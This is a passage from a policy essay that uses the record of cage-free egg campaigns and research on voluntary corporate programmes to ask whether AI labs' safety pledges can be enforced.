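A boycott can also change how other audiences treat a company. McDonnell and colleagues found that boycotted companies won fewer government contracts and received fewer invitations to appear before Congress, and that politicians returned more of their donations. The politicians and officials presumably wanted to avoid association with an unpopular company. In the cost model, one audience's anger raised C by changing how another audience behaved. This is unlikely to happen when the government itself wants the pledge broken, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

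### A decade of campaigning over eggs

Since about 2014, campaigners have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They collect promises with deadlines, check on progress, and publish the names of companies that fall behind. According to Bollard and Buckland (2025), more than 2,700 companies have made the promise, most with a deadline of 2025. Bollard and Buckland work for Open Philanthropy, which funds the campaigns.

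The early results of cage-free egg pledges look excellent. By August 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that the count covered 1,147 companies. The rate had risen from 89 percent a year earlier, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, a post for the Humane League, one of the main campaign groups.

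Campaigners produced these figures, and they have reasons to present their work as effective. The calculation also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a very large supermarket chain, and it covers only about two-fifths of the companies that made pledges. Companies with early deadlines may have been the ones that expected the change to be easy.

Several of the largest egg buyers that pledged to go cage-free by 2025 did not do so. Walmart and Kroger, which made their pledges in 2016, announced before the deadline that they would miss it. Only 20 percent of the eggs sold in Walmart's American stores in its 2022 financial year were cage-free, according to WATTAgNet's *Walmart, Kroger will not meet 2025 cage-free commitments*. Walmart blamed its customers and suppliers for not keeping pace. Target also delayed, although cage-free eggs made up 68 percent of its egg revenue, the Star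 Tribune reported. In Canada, the campaign group Mercy For Animals found that none of the top grocers it assessed had met its own target, according to Retail Insider's *Canadian Retailers Falling Short on Cage-Free Egg Pledges* (2025).

McDonald's, by contrast, met its pledge well ahead of the deadline. A restaurant can spread the extra cost of better eggs across the price of a whole meal, whereas a grocer that stops selling the cheapest carton may lose shoppers who want it. The temptation to break the pledge, G, was therefore probably much greater for grocers, and persistent campaigning did not overcome it at several of the biggest of them.

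Even so, the cage-free share of American laying hens rose from about 6 percent in 2014 to 20 percent around the start of 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, and reached 45.7 percent by August 2025. Campaigners can't claim all of that increase, because the law required some companies to change regardless of what they had promised. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that ten American states had restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the European Union had banned the barest cages from 2012.

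Cage-free eggs made up 26 percent of Costco's egg sales in 2015, when campaigners made the company a major target, and 89 percent about four years later. By then, four of its biggest competitors were still between 12 and 29 percent. But Costco had started at roughly the level its competitors reached years later, so its customers may have been more willing to pay for cage-free eggs from the beginning.

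Campaigning also continued after the deadline. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) names companies with overdue pledges in three reports, for food service, packaged goods and restaurants. In the cost model, permanent staff who check every company each year keep d × r from falling over time, so a company can't rely on the public forgetting.

AI watchdogs could copy this method for pledges that are easy to keep and count, such as publishing a safety report on the day of release. But they have fewer people than the egg campaigns had, and the campaigns' other advantages are harder to reproduce. Campaigners could win over one company and use its example to press hundreds of similar ones, while only a few labs matter at the frontier of AI. A farmer who has replaced cages with open barns also has little reason to put the cages back, whereas a lab that delays one model for safety faces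 the same hard choice with the next, while its rivals try to overtake it.

### Pledges that reassure the people watching

A pledge may weaken the pressure behind it by convincing people that the problem is under control. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that often demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their support for regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules.

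The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. Malhotra told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) that companies may restrain themselves to signal that they are already solving a problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

In the cost model, this lowers r, because people who feel reassured are less likely to respond to a breach. It also lowers C if what a lab fears most is a strict law. The result gives some support to Gantt's argument that Anthropic's limits on military use could have made Congress less likely to act, but it applies better to the joint pledges. Voluntary measures reduced the demand for regulation most when participation was broad. Nearly all the leading American labs joined the White House and Seoul commitments,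 whereas Anthropic was acting almost alone.

These experiments record what people want after learning about a programme, but legislation also depends on lobbying, elections and accidents. A pledge can reduce public demand for a law while making the law easier to write, as the labs' safety frameworks did. Environmental regulation is an old subject on which many people already have opinions. Voters who know less about AI may be easier to reassure, or may trust the companies less to begin with.

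Activists have a reason to keep up the pressure after a company makes a promise. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between a company and activists, with and without a government that might regulate. Without a regulator, activists were willing to maintain a costly boycott to make the company restrain itself. When the government might step in, the company restrained itself to forestall regulation, and activists boycotted to make regulation more likely. By this logic, a watchdog that wants a strong AI law may gain little from praising a lab's voluntary pledge, even if the lab is keeping it. But where legislation looks unlikely, as it does in Washington under Trump, a lab has less regulation to forestall, and activists have more reason to settle for a voluntary promise and try to enforce it themselves.
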